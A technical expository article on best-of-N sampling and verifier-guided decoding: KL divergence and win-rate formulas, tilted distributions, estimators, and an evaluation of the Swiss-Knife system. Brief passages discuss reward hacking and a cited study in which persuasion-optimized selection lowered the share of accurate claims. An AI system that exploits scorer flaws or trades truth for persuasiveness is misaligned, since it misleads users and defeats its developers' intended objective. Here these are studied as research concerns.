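# Best-of-N Sampling and Verifier-Guided Decoding: Changing a Language Model's Objective at Inference Time

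## Competence from a model, objective from a scorer

Best-of-N sampling steers a language model without retraining it. The model produces N replies to the same prompt, a separate program rates each reply, and the system returns the one with the highest rating. Verifier-guided decoding rates the text while it is unfinished and uses the ratings to steer what the model writes next. Both are forms of inference-time alignment, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes as steering a frozen model with outside reward signals while it generates text. The main attraction is avoiding the expense of retraining a large model, which a developer may have to do again for every new application or change in safety rules.

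Suppose someone asks a model whether to move their savings into a single technology stock, and the model writes eight replies. In reply 2, it declines to recommend anything and suggests a financial adviser. In reply 5, it makes a fluent case for buying, with growth figures. The other six fall somewhere in between. A scorer that rates caution selects reply 2, while one that rates persuasiveness selects reply 5. The weights, the prompt and the eight replies are the same in both cases, so the scorer alone determines whether the system behaves like a careful assistant or a salesman.

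In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 political conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, they used it to pick the reply with the largest predicted shift from at least 12 candidates. With two open models from Meta's Llama family, this selection added an average of 2.32 percentage points to the shift in British participants' opinions. It raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching a version of the far larger GPT-4o. The share of accurate claims, which was not part of the score, fell by 2.22 points.

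According to *Safety Game* (2025), a paper on safe selection, a ranker that scores only risk puts flat refusals above replies that are both safe and informative. Chittepu and colleagues therefore use two scorers, one for helpfulness (r) and one for harmfulness (c), and rate each reply by r − λc, where λ sets how heavily harmfulness counts. Raising λ makes the system more cautious without changing the model.

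Systems like these suggest that the model supplies the competence and the scorer supplies the objective. Whether that is really so is harder to settle, and we need to define some terms before we can even ask.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce a reply, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because of the random draw, one prompt can yield eight different replies. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

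π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model's sampling distribution for a prompt gives the probability of every possible reply. Any particular long reply is very improbable. If a reply has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, the model produces that exact text about once in 2 × 10¹⁹ draws. Selection therefore depends on the combined probability of all replies of a kind, such as all refusals. Coverage is the combined probability of the kind one wants.

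Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, fits these probabilities to an enormous body of text. A raw model, which has only been pretrained, continues documents and is not very good at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prompts the raw Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

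Post-training is everything developers do to a raw model to make it useful. In Lambert's account, they first fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, then adjust it toward human preferences, and finally train it on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers often use "base model" only for a raw model, but in a selection system it means whichever model proposes the outputs, raw or post-trained. Its weights stay fixed during selection.

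### Reward models and verifiers

A scorer is any function that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. One large family, reward models, comes from preferences. Developers show people, or another AI model, two replies to a prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fit a function r so that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

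This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. A reply that scores 1 point above its rival should win about 73% of comparisons, and a 2-point lead should win about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) therefore point out in *Swiss-Knife* that a single reward value means little until it is compared with those of other candidates. A reward model is also inexact by construction, since it generalizes from a finite set of judgments to replies that nobody judged.

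Verifiers check correctness, and some do so exactly. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Unit tests run a program and compare its results with the expected ones. Even an exact check covers only what it tests, so a program can pass every unit test and still fail on an untested input. A math word problem or a question about a contract may have no exact check, so developers train a model to estimate the probability that an answer is right. These learned verifiers make mistakes, as reward models do.

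A process verifier scores unfinished outputs as well as complete ones, so a system can abandon a bad line of reasoning partway through. Much of the literature, including *Saffron-1* (2025), uses the term "process reward model" for a learned process verifier.

### Training on a reward

Best-of-N uses a score to pick a reply without changing the model, while reinforcement learning (RL) uses the score to change the model's weights. Over many thousands of prompts, a training program samples replies from the model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from a reward model built on human judgments, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when they come from an exact verifier. Both methods produce an RL-trained policy, which earns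 high scores with a single sample.

A policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to outputs given a prompt. A base model is a policy, and so is a base model combined with a selection step. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes this explicit for best-of-N, which it also calls rejection sampling. The combination takes a prompt and returns a reply with some randomness, and it needs no further training. Because selection and RL both produce policies, we can compare how far each moves from the base model.

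The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. For a new policy π and an original policy π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Take a case with only two outcomes. The original model refuses a certain request 10% of the time and answers it 90% of the time, and the new policy refuses half the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), which comes to 0.80 − 0.29, or about 0.51 nats. A policy that always refuses sits ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from the original. If the original model never refused at all, the divergence of any policy that sometimes does would be infinite. The measure is not symmetric, either. Starting from the half-and-half policy and moving to the 10% one costs 0.37 nats.

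RLHF normally maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where the developer chooses β. Chittepu and colleagues say the penalty preserves the quality of the language and guards against overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality of the output falls. Best-of-N has no such penalty. The number of samples limits the divergence instead, as the formulas for its output distribution make precise.

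### Direct and amortized optimization

Selection and RL are different kinds of process, even when they use the same scorer. In the blog post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge explains the difference using terms borrowed from statistics. Direct optimization searches for a good answer at the moment of use. For example, a chess program may search a tree of possible moves and pick the best branch, starting afresh at every move. Amortized optimization does most of the computation beforehand. It fits a function to a set of problems and solutions, and that function then maps each new problem straight to an answer with little further computation. This spreads the initial computation over every later use.

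Direct and amortized optimizers differ most when computing power is unlimited. A direct optimizer then finds the best possible solution. An amortized optimizer converges on the best prediction of what a solution would look like, given its training data, so if the data contain no excellent solutions, more computing power will not produce them. Millidge argues that their safety properties differ as a result. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior, so its safety depends almost entirely on the function it maximizes. An amortized optimizer tends to stay near its past behavior, and the risk lies more in how it generalizes to unfamiliar cases.

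A reader commenting under the post applies the distinction to language models. Rejection sampling with a reward model is the direct case, because it needs no training beyond the reward model but has to generate many replies at every use and throw most of them away. RLHF is the amortized case, because the search for high-scoring replies happens during training and the finished model generates only one reply. The commenter concedes that the fit is imperfect, since Millidge described learning from solved examples and RL learns from rewards.

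Best-of-N combines direct search with a fully amortized network, which proposes the replies to be searched. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was similar in that a trained network suggested moves and a tree search chose among them. Because the proposals come from the base model, as N grows, best-of-N approaches the highest-scoring reply to which that model gives any probability, which may not be the highest-scoring reply that anyone could write.

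The boundary is less clear inside the models. Millidge counts step-by-step reasoning in text as a rudimentary form of direct optimization, so a model that reasons at length before it answers already mixes the two. A trained network might also search internally, without writing anything down. Millidge thought the fixed-length computation of current networks made powerful internal search difficult, but expressed uncertainty about this. A reader objected that nobody knows what architecture such a search requires.

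RL spreads the objective through the model's weights, so steering the model toward a new objective requires another training run. Best-of-N keeps the objective in a separate scorer, which can be swapped without retraining the model. Karmakar and colleagues classify alignment methods by where the objective is stored. Their own system keeps it separate, using two frozen models and a set of interchangeable scorers, and switches objectives in 0.05 milliseconds.

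### The orthogonality thesis

Keeping the objective in a separate component recalls the orthogonality thesis from the philosophy of AI. Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Exceptions include very simple systems, which may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and intelligent systems that want to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

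The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom adds that it does not imply that giving a powerful system a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article, explains that the claim concerns the whole space of possible designs. It requires that at least one suitable agent could exist for a given goal, and it allows for architectures that accept only certain goals.

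One argument for the thesis describes a system much like best-of-N. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world, and does so accurately. A much less capable agent with a goal G asks the Oracle what would follow from each available action, then picks the action that best serves G. Together they amount to a superintelligent agent with goal G, and pairing the same Oracle with a different agent would give a different goal. In a best-of-N system, the language model roughly fills the Oracle's role and the scorer fills the agent's. The analogy is loose because the Oracle predicts the results of actions the agent gives it, while a language model also determines which options the scorer can choose from.

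Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that one could build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a finished system can switch goals while it operates. A planner with a separate world model and reward function has the runtime kind, because either part can be replaced. A policy trained with RL generally lacks it, because what it learned under one reward may be useless under another. Millidge argues that developers build inflexible systems anyway because they are more efficient, since a system that must be ready for any goal has to carry a lot of knowledge that it never uses for its current one.

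Best-of-N looks like a working example of combining competence with a separate objective at runtime, which is why people find it interesting beyond its uses in products. The model is already trained and has broad knowledge, and a scorer supplies the objective. The claim that existing models can be given new objectives this way is stronger than Bostrom's thesis, which requires only that some possible design work. A failure would therefore leave his thesis intact, but it would count against the more practical hope that developers can choose what their existing models are for.

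### The argument in four premises

The hope can be put as an argument. Its conclusion is that a developer with a capable model can obtain a capable system with almost any objective by supplying the right scorer. The premises are these:

1. Changing the scorer changes what the system pursues.
2. The base model contributes competence and no objective of its own.
3. Selection can reach a wide range of behavior at an affordable cost.
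4. The scorer still means what it should when selection is strong.

The word "pursues" in premise 1 need not imply a mind. Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. One changed reply about one technology stock is not enough to show this for selection. Outputs across many unrelated prompts should share whatever quality the scorer rates, and with a new scorer they should share a different quality.

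Premise 2 is that the sampling distribution doesn't favor some aims over others, or at least not enough to matter. The scorer picks one of the eight replies, but all eight are drawn from that distribution, so any such bias could reach the user whichever scorer is used.

Premise 3 depends on how much compute sampling takes. A behavior that appears in one reply out of ten takes ten draws on average to find, and one that appears in one out of a million takes a million. Whether that is too much compute depends on the alternative. The natural comparison is RL, which takes a lot of compute once, for training, and then needs only one draw per prompt.

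Premise 4 concerns the scorer's errors. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the standard worry, reward hacking, in which weaknesses in the reward model raise a reply's estimated reward without the reply being any better. With an exact verifier, the worry is that passing the check may not be what the developer wanted.

The third and fourth premises are harder to satisfy together than separately. If the model rarely produces a behavior, finding it takes many samples, and each extra sample is another chance for an inexact scorer to rate a reply too highly.

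## What best-of-N sampling does to the output distribution

For a prompt x, best-of-N draws N outputs independently from a base model π₀ and returns the one that the scorer r scores highest, breaking ties at random. The resulting policy has an exact formula, which we can use to work out how far a scorer can shift the output distribution from π₀ with N samples.

Best-of-N sampling only compares scores. As Sriraman and Block point out, multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change which output wins, and neither does any other transformation that keeps the scores in the same order. So we can replace each score with a rank. An output's score rank u is the probability that a fresh draw from the base model scores no higher. An output with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the base model would write for that prompt.

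### The density of the selected output

Suppose for now that scores never tie and that no single output has more than a negligible probability. The rank of one random draw is then uniform between 0 and 1, since a tenth of draws land in the bottom tenth of the ranking, and so on. All N draws have ranks below u with probability u^N. That is also the probability that the highest of them is below u, and its derivative, N·u^(N−1), is the density of the winner's rank. A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so selection multiplies the probability of each output by N·u^(N−1):

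π_N(y | x) = N · u(y)^(N−1) · π₀(y | x)

With N = 4, the very best outputs become four times as likely. A median output becomes half as likely, because 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, and an output at the 25th percentile becomes one sixteenth as likely.

Best-of-N sampling can raise the probability of any behavior by at most a factor of N, so rare behavior stays rare unless N is large. If the base model produces some behavior once in a thousand replies, best-of-64 can produce it in at most 64 replies out of a thousand, even if the scorer is designed to select it.

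The multiplier also depends on the output only through its rank, so selection preserves the base model's proportions among outputs with the same score. For example, if the score depends on caution but not politeness, then among equally cautious replies, the selected ones will be polite exactly as often as the base model's.

### KL divergence and win rate

The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of the multiplier, taken over selected outputs:

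KL(π_N ‖ π₀) = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · ln[N·u^(N−1)] du = ln N + (N−1) · ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · ln u du

Integration by parts gives −1/N for the last integral, so

KL(π_N ‖ π₀) = ln N − (N−1)/N

The win rate is the probability that one output from the new policy outscores one from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. An output of rank u beats a fresh draw with probability u, so the win rate is the average rank of the selected output:

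∫₀¹ u · N·u^(N−1) du = N/(N+1)

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains this result without calculus. If we draw N + 1 outputs and give N of them to best-of-N and one to the base model, each output is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-N wins N times out of N + 1.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate against the base model | Share of base-model outputs that become more likely |
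|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 37% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 17% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 6.4% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.90% | 0.68% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% | 0.018% |

Going from 64 samples to 1,024 takes 16 times as much sampling compute and adds less than 3 nats of KL divergence. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post on optimizing imperfect objectives, offers an intuition for this slow growth. Best-of-N roughly keeps only the top 1/N of the distribution. Sampling only from a set with base probability p makes everything in that set 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p), which is ln N for the top 1/N. The exact figure for best-of-N is almost one nat lower for large N because the cutoff isn't strict. About 37% of batches contain nothing from the top 1/N, so the selected sample comes from further down.

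Each additional nat therefore takes about 2.7 times as many samples. OpenAI reports that on tasks such as summarization, RL could typically move the model about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 outputs per prompt to move it that far (the last row of the table).

Neither formula depends on which scorer is used. In the savings example, a scorer for caution and a scorer for persuasiveness would each shift the model's output distribution by 3.17 nats at N = 64, and under each, the selected reply would outscore an ordinary one 98.5% of the time. The same would be true of a scorer that assigned every possible reply an arbitrary number. This supports the premise that changing the scorer changes what the system optimizes for, at least on a single prompt, because selection favors high scores equally strongly under every scorer. But the win rate doesn't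 measure how much better the selected replies are.

How much best-of-N sampling can raise the average score depends on how widely the base model's scores vary. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if the scores' tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy at a given KL divergence from the base model can raise the average score by at most σ·√(2·KL). For best-of-16 this ceiling is 1.92σ, and the actual gain with exactly normal scores is about 1.77σ. For best-of-1,024 the ceiling is 3.44σ, which is less than double despite 64 times as many samples. The ceiling applies to any algorithm at the same KL divergence, including RL training. Larger gains are possible if the base model occasionally produces exceptional outputs, because its scores then have a heavier upper tail.

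### When the KL formula is too high

Many papers used ln N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 1 and the other 0. Best-of-N returns the worse output only if all N draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^N. At N = 4, the better output has probability 15/16, and the divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At N = 64, best-of-N returns the better output almost every time. The divergence is then about 0.69 nats, close to its maximum of ln 2, while the formula gives 3.17 and keeps growing with N. The win rate levels off at 75%, because the base model also produces the better output half the time, and each tie counts as half a win.

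For outputs with distinct scores, the exact probability is

π_N(y | x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

where F(y) is the probability that a base-model draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. When each output is very improbable, F and F⁻ nearly coincide and this becomes the density given earlier.

Mroueh's proof shows why the formula ln N − (N−1)/N can overestimate the KL divergence but never underestimate it. Best-of-N sampling is equivalent to drawing N random numbers between 0 and 1, keeping the largest, and looking up which output sits at that position in the ranking. The formula is the exact divergence between the distribution of the largest number and that of a single random number. If an output occupies a whole stretch of the ranking, the lookup discards the position within that stretch, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence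 (the data-processing inequality). When scores are continuous and every position corresponds to a different output, no information is lost and the formula is exact. Beirami and colleagues had assumed a finite set of outputs with distinct scores. Mroueh assumes neither, so the proof also covers ties.

How much this matters depends on N times the base probability of the returned output. If the product is far below 1, the batch is unlikely to contain the same output twice, and the formula is accurate. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. This bound is usually tiny for replies of several hundred tokens, but the formula can be inaccurate for short factual answers. When Google's Gemma 9B was asked "What is the capital of France?", with the model's own log-probability as the score, the formula was already clearly too high at around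 20 samples.

Long outputs can run into the same problem when the scorer is coarse. Thousands of different programs may pass a set of unit tests and so get the same score. With a pass-or-fail verifier and a base model that passes with probability p, the divergence of best-of-N can't exceed ln(1/p), because more samples have no further effect once every returned output passes. In the earlier example of a model that refuses a request 10% of the time, scoring refusals 1 and everything else 0 limits the divergence to 2.30 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.93 at N = 1,024.

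Researchers often compare methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence from the base model. The formula for best-of-N overestimates this divergence, so the method's real trade-off is at least as good as it appears in plots that use the formula.

### The tilted distribution

The RLHF objective, average reward minus a KL penalty, is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

and the policy that maximizes it has a simple form. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, derive it by moving the reward inside the logarithm:

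J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / (π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) ]

The expression in the inner brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Let Z be its sum over all outputs, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting gives J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the optimum is π*, the tilted distribution, which reweights the base distribution by the exponential of the score.

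In the earlier example, the model refuses 10% of the time. If a refusal scores one point more than an answer, tilting with β = 1 multiplies the odds of refusal by e and raises the refusal rate to 23%. A weaker penalty of β = 0.5 raises it to 45%, and β = 0.25 raises it to 86%. With the same scorer, best-of-4 refuses 34% of the time and best-of-8 refuses 57%.

The tilt and best-of-N both reweight what the base model already produces, but only the tilt depends on the size of score differences. If refusals score two points more instead of one, the tilted policy with β = 1 goes from 23% refusals to 45%, while best-of-4 stays at 34%. A reward model that exaggerates score differences therefore shifts the tilted policy further but doesn't change best-of-N. Best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by at most N, while the tilt has no fixed cap.

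### How close best-of-N comes to the optimum

The tilted distribution earns the highest average score at its distance from the base model. Best-of-N generally earns somewhat less. But raw scores from a reward model have no natural unit, and Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, ask instead which policy has the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. The win rate is the average rank, so the problem is the same as before with u in place of r, and the solution is a tilt in the rank:

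π_c(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(c·u(y)) · c / (e^c − 1)

where a larger c means a stronger tilt. Gui and colleagues then compare this optimum with best-of-N at equal divergence. The difference is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal policy about 67.6%. By N = 16 the difference is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

The best-of-N distribution is so close to the optimal one because nearly all selected outputs rank near the top. Best-of-N weights an output of rank u by u^(N−1), which equals e^((N−1)·ln u). When u is close to 1, ln u is very nearly u − 1, so the weight is approximately exponential in the rank, as the optimal weight is.

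This result is surprisingly strong for such a crude algorithm. An RL-trained policy might match best-of-N's win rate with a single draw, but it can't do meaningfully better without moving further from the base model. The result assumes continuous scores, and wins are judged by the same scorer that selects the responses. KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of side effects. Gui and colleagues found large differences between models in response length that their KL estimates didn't reflect.

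Sriraman and Block prove a related result for imperfect reward models. If N is well chosen, best-of-N is optimal for the true win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, among all methods that only sample from the base model and query the reward model. Earlier theorists judged best-of-N suboptimal, but they measured the average true reward, which a few rare outputs with extreme values can dominate.

Best-of-N is nearly optimal for a given KL divergence, but not for a given amount of compute. Beirami and colleagues compare it with a method that keeps drawing until an output's score reaches a fixed threshold. If a fraction w of outputs qualify, the threshold method takes 1/w draws on average, with a divergence of ln(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. At the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, it wins 92.0% of comparisons instead of 94.1%, but needs only about 6 draws. With 16 draws on average, it wins 96.9%, at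 2.77 nats. Best-of-N is therefore the better choice for a developer who cares most about preserving the base model's other abilities. The threshold method is better for one who only wants high scores for the compute used, provided they know where to set the threshold.

The optimal policy for win rate is a tilt in the rank, and RLHF aims at a tilt in the score. Best-of-N matches the latter exactly only for one shape of score distribution. Setting the two multipliers equal,

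N · u^(N−1) = e^(r/β) / Z

and solving for r gives r = b + β(N−1)·ln u, where b is a constant. The score must be a logarithm of the rank. In other words, there is a maximum score b, and the base model's outputs fall short of it by amounts that follow an exponential distribution with mean β(N−1). Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient when scores are continuous. Under such a scorer, increasing N has exactly the same effect as lowering β.

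Real outputs are discrete, so the two policies can't match exactly, but the difference can be tiny. For d equally likely outputs with logarithmic scores, Balasundaram and Rameshwar find that the divergence between the policies is about N / (8(N−2)d²). With N = 10 and 100 possible outputs, that is less than 0.00002 nats. However, a reward model's scores are not guaranteed to be logarithmic.

For other scorers, we have to rely on bounds and limits. For scores between −B and B, Mroueh bounds the divergence between best-of-N and the tilted policy that has a KL budget of ln N. The bound contains a factor of 1/√N, but also a factor that grows exponentially as the tilt gets stronger and can easily outweigh the first. For scores spread evenly between −1 and 1 and N = 4, the bound is over 350,000 nats, while the actual divergence is about 0.4.

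Balasundaram and Rameshwar also study very long outputs. They model text as a Markov chain, in which each token depends on a limited number of preceding tokens, and assume that the total score is a sum of local scores. If N grows exponentially with output length, the divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilted policy shrinks to zero. This extends an earlier result for independent tokens. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token reply requires an N of about 485 million. The result covers only divergence per token, so the two distributions over whole replies may still differ.

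Soft best-of-N removes the need for any special score distribution by picking among the N outputs at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/β). According to Jiao and colleagues, it converges to the tilted distribution as N grows. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) reports that at any finite N, soft best-of-N stays closer to the base model than the tilted distribution does.

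### Estimating every N from one pool

The formulas give the KL divergence and the win rate in advance, but a developer has to measure the quality of the selected outputs. The obvious way is to run best-of-N many times and average the results. For N = 64, each data point requires 64 outputs, and this method doesn't reuse them to measure best-of-32.

*WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, contains a much cheaper method. Draw one pool of K outputs and score them all. Any N of them, chosen without looking at the scores, make up a fair run of best-of-N, so averaging over every possible subset of size N gives an unbiased estimate. There is no need to list the subsets. Sort the pool from the lowest score to the highest. The output in position i wins exactly those subsets whose other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 positions below it. The estimate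 is therefore

Σ v_i · C(i−1, N−1) / C(K, N), for i from N to K

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and v_i is the quality of output i as measured by a separate judge.

Suppose the scorer ranks a pool of four outputs from worst to best, and the judge gives them 3, 5, 8 and 6 points in that order. The output with the most points from the judge is only second-best in the scorer's ranking.

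| N | Weight on worst | Weight on second | Weight on third | Weight on best | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.0 |

Four outputs are enough to produce the whole curve, including the decline at the end, where a larger N favors the output that the scorer overrates. In practice, developers average such curves over many prompts and can then plot quality against ln N − (N−1)/N to see how it changes with distance from the base model. When scores tie, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a comparison of selection and RL for image generators, gives each tied output the average quality of its group, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

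If quality is simply right or wrong and the scorer is an exact verifier, best-of-N succeeds whenever the batch contains at least one correct output. The estimate then reduces to the standard one for pass@k. With c correct outputs in a pool of K, it is

pass@k = 1 − C(K−c, k) / C(K, k)

Three correct answers in a pool of 100 give a pass@10 of 27.3%. Treating 3% as the true success rate and computing 1 − 0.97¹⁰ gives 26.3%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@10 on average. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), a paper on training models to simplify formal proofs, generalizes pass@k to the expected maximum of numerical scores. It also derives the expected minimum by reversing the signs of the scores, which is useful when lower is better, as with proof length.

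The pool must contain at least N outputs. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists for a pool of fewer than k outputs. Estimates are also unreliable when N is close to the pool size K, because at N = K the estimate for each prompt depends on a single output.

The quality measure should also be independent of the scores that picked the winner. If a scorer is noisy, the winning output probably got a lucky score, and averaging the winning scores counts that luck as quality. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) prove that when a judge scores each candidate several times, those scores alone allow an unbiased estimate only if the selection step leaves at least one unused for evaluation. If selection needs every score, scoring the winner once more is enough.

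## Changing the scorer while the model stays fixed

The argument's first premise is that changing the scorer changes what the system pursues. This is easy to show for a single prompt. Suppose the model has written four replies to the question about moving savings into one technology stock. One scorer rates how informative each reply is and another rates how cautious it is, both out of 10.

| Reply | Informative | Cautious | Equal mix | Equal mix, caution out of 100 |
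|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines and suggests an adviser | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 45.5 |
| B: explains the risk and suggests a diversified fund | 6 | 8 | 7.0 | 43.0 |
| C: gives detailed arguments for and against buying | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 29.0 |
| D: argues for buying, with growth figures | 7 | 1 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The first scorer selects C and the second selects A, while an equal mix of the two selects B. If caution has weight w and informativeness has weight 1 − w, C wins when w is below 0.40, B wins between 0.40 and 0.83, and A wins above 0.83. D never wins, because C scores higher on both.

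The last column shows what happens if the caution scorer switches to a scale out of 100. It still ranks the replies in the same order, and the developer still uses equal weights, but A now wins. In effect, caution has 91% of the weight. With a single scorer, rescaling never changes the winner. Adding a constant to one scorer's output doesn't change the winner either, because every candidate gains the same amount.

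Two reward models rarely have the same scale. One remedy is to normalize each scorer's ratings within each batch by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. The equal mix then gives B 0.45, C 0.34, A −0.31 and D −0.48, whether caution is scored out of 10 or out of 100. But if all four replies were almost equally cautious, dividing by a tiny standard deviation would make trivial differences count as much as large ones.

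### Swiss-Knife

Karmakar and colleagues designed Swiss-Knife for changing objectives while a system is running. They define the alignment specification as the set of scorers and their weights. An operator can edit this specification at runtime without any training.

Its two frozen models come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. A drafter with 3 billion parameters proposes seven candidates for the next step of a reply. Three scorers, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then rate each candidate. Each scorer is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model, in this case a 7-billion-parameter "backbone". Karmakar and colleagues trained the adapters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. A candidate's score is

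μ = (β/L) · Σ [ln π_adapted(token) − ln π_backbone(token)]

where L is the candidate's length in tokens and β is 0.1. A candidate scores well if the adapted model finds it more probable than the unmodified backbone does.

After normalizing and weighting the scores, the system compares candidates in pairs. Each has a combined score μ and an uncertainty σ, and candidate i beats candidate j with probability

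P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the savings example, B's normalized score is 0.11 above C's. If both have an uncertainty of 0.1, B wins with probability 78%, but if both have an uncertainty of 1, it wins with probability only 53%. The actual matches also count how probable the drafter finds each candidate, and this fluency term has as much nominal weight as the three scorers together. Five rounds of matches update a chess-style rating for each candidate. The system then picks the next step at random, favoring candidates with high ratings and high scores.

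Karmakar and colleagues prove that this procedure is more stable than simply taking the highest score. If the top two scores differ by 0.1, errors of just over 0.05 in opposite directions are enough to change the winner. In Swiss-Knife, the same errors shift the selection probabilities only in proportion to their size. Some of that stability comes from the random draw, since a step in the same proof implies that a random draw based on raw scores would also be stable.

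The main test used seven settings of the weights, with 120 prompts each. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rated the replies for quality, safety and honesty, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Swiss-Knife scored 0.797, compared with 0.750 for the strongest alternative.

That alternative was the 7B backbone with no steering. Ordinary best-of-N with seven samples scored slightly lower, at 0.742. The comparison also changes the model as well as the selection method, because Swiss-Knife's text comes from the 3B drafter, which had different post-training. Karmakar and colleagues give no score for the drafter alone, so some of the improvement could be due to the drafter.

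### How much the weights changed

The overall score doesn't tell us whether the system follows its specification. For that, the replies have to change when the weights do.

| Weights | Judged quality | Judged safety | Judged honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on helpfulness | 0.799 | 0.955 | 0.651 |
| All on honesty | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.649 |
| All on harmlessness | 0.799 | 0.973 | 0.680 |
| Equal | 0.801 | 0.960 | 0.685 |

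Safety moved in the expected direction, but by less than 0.02. Honesty was lowest when the honesty scorer had all the weight. Across all settings, the rank correlation between an objective's weight and the judged result was 0.21, which is not statistically significant with so few settings. The overall score varied by 0.028 as the weights changed, about the same as the 0.030 variation between runs of the unsteered backbone, which ignores the weights.

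Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the steering is weak and describe the weights as tuning the system rather than switching it. One likely reason is that the final draw is close to random. With the published settings, a candidate one standard deviation above average in both rating and combined score is only about 1.4 times as likely to be picked as an average one.

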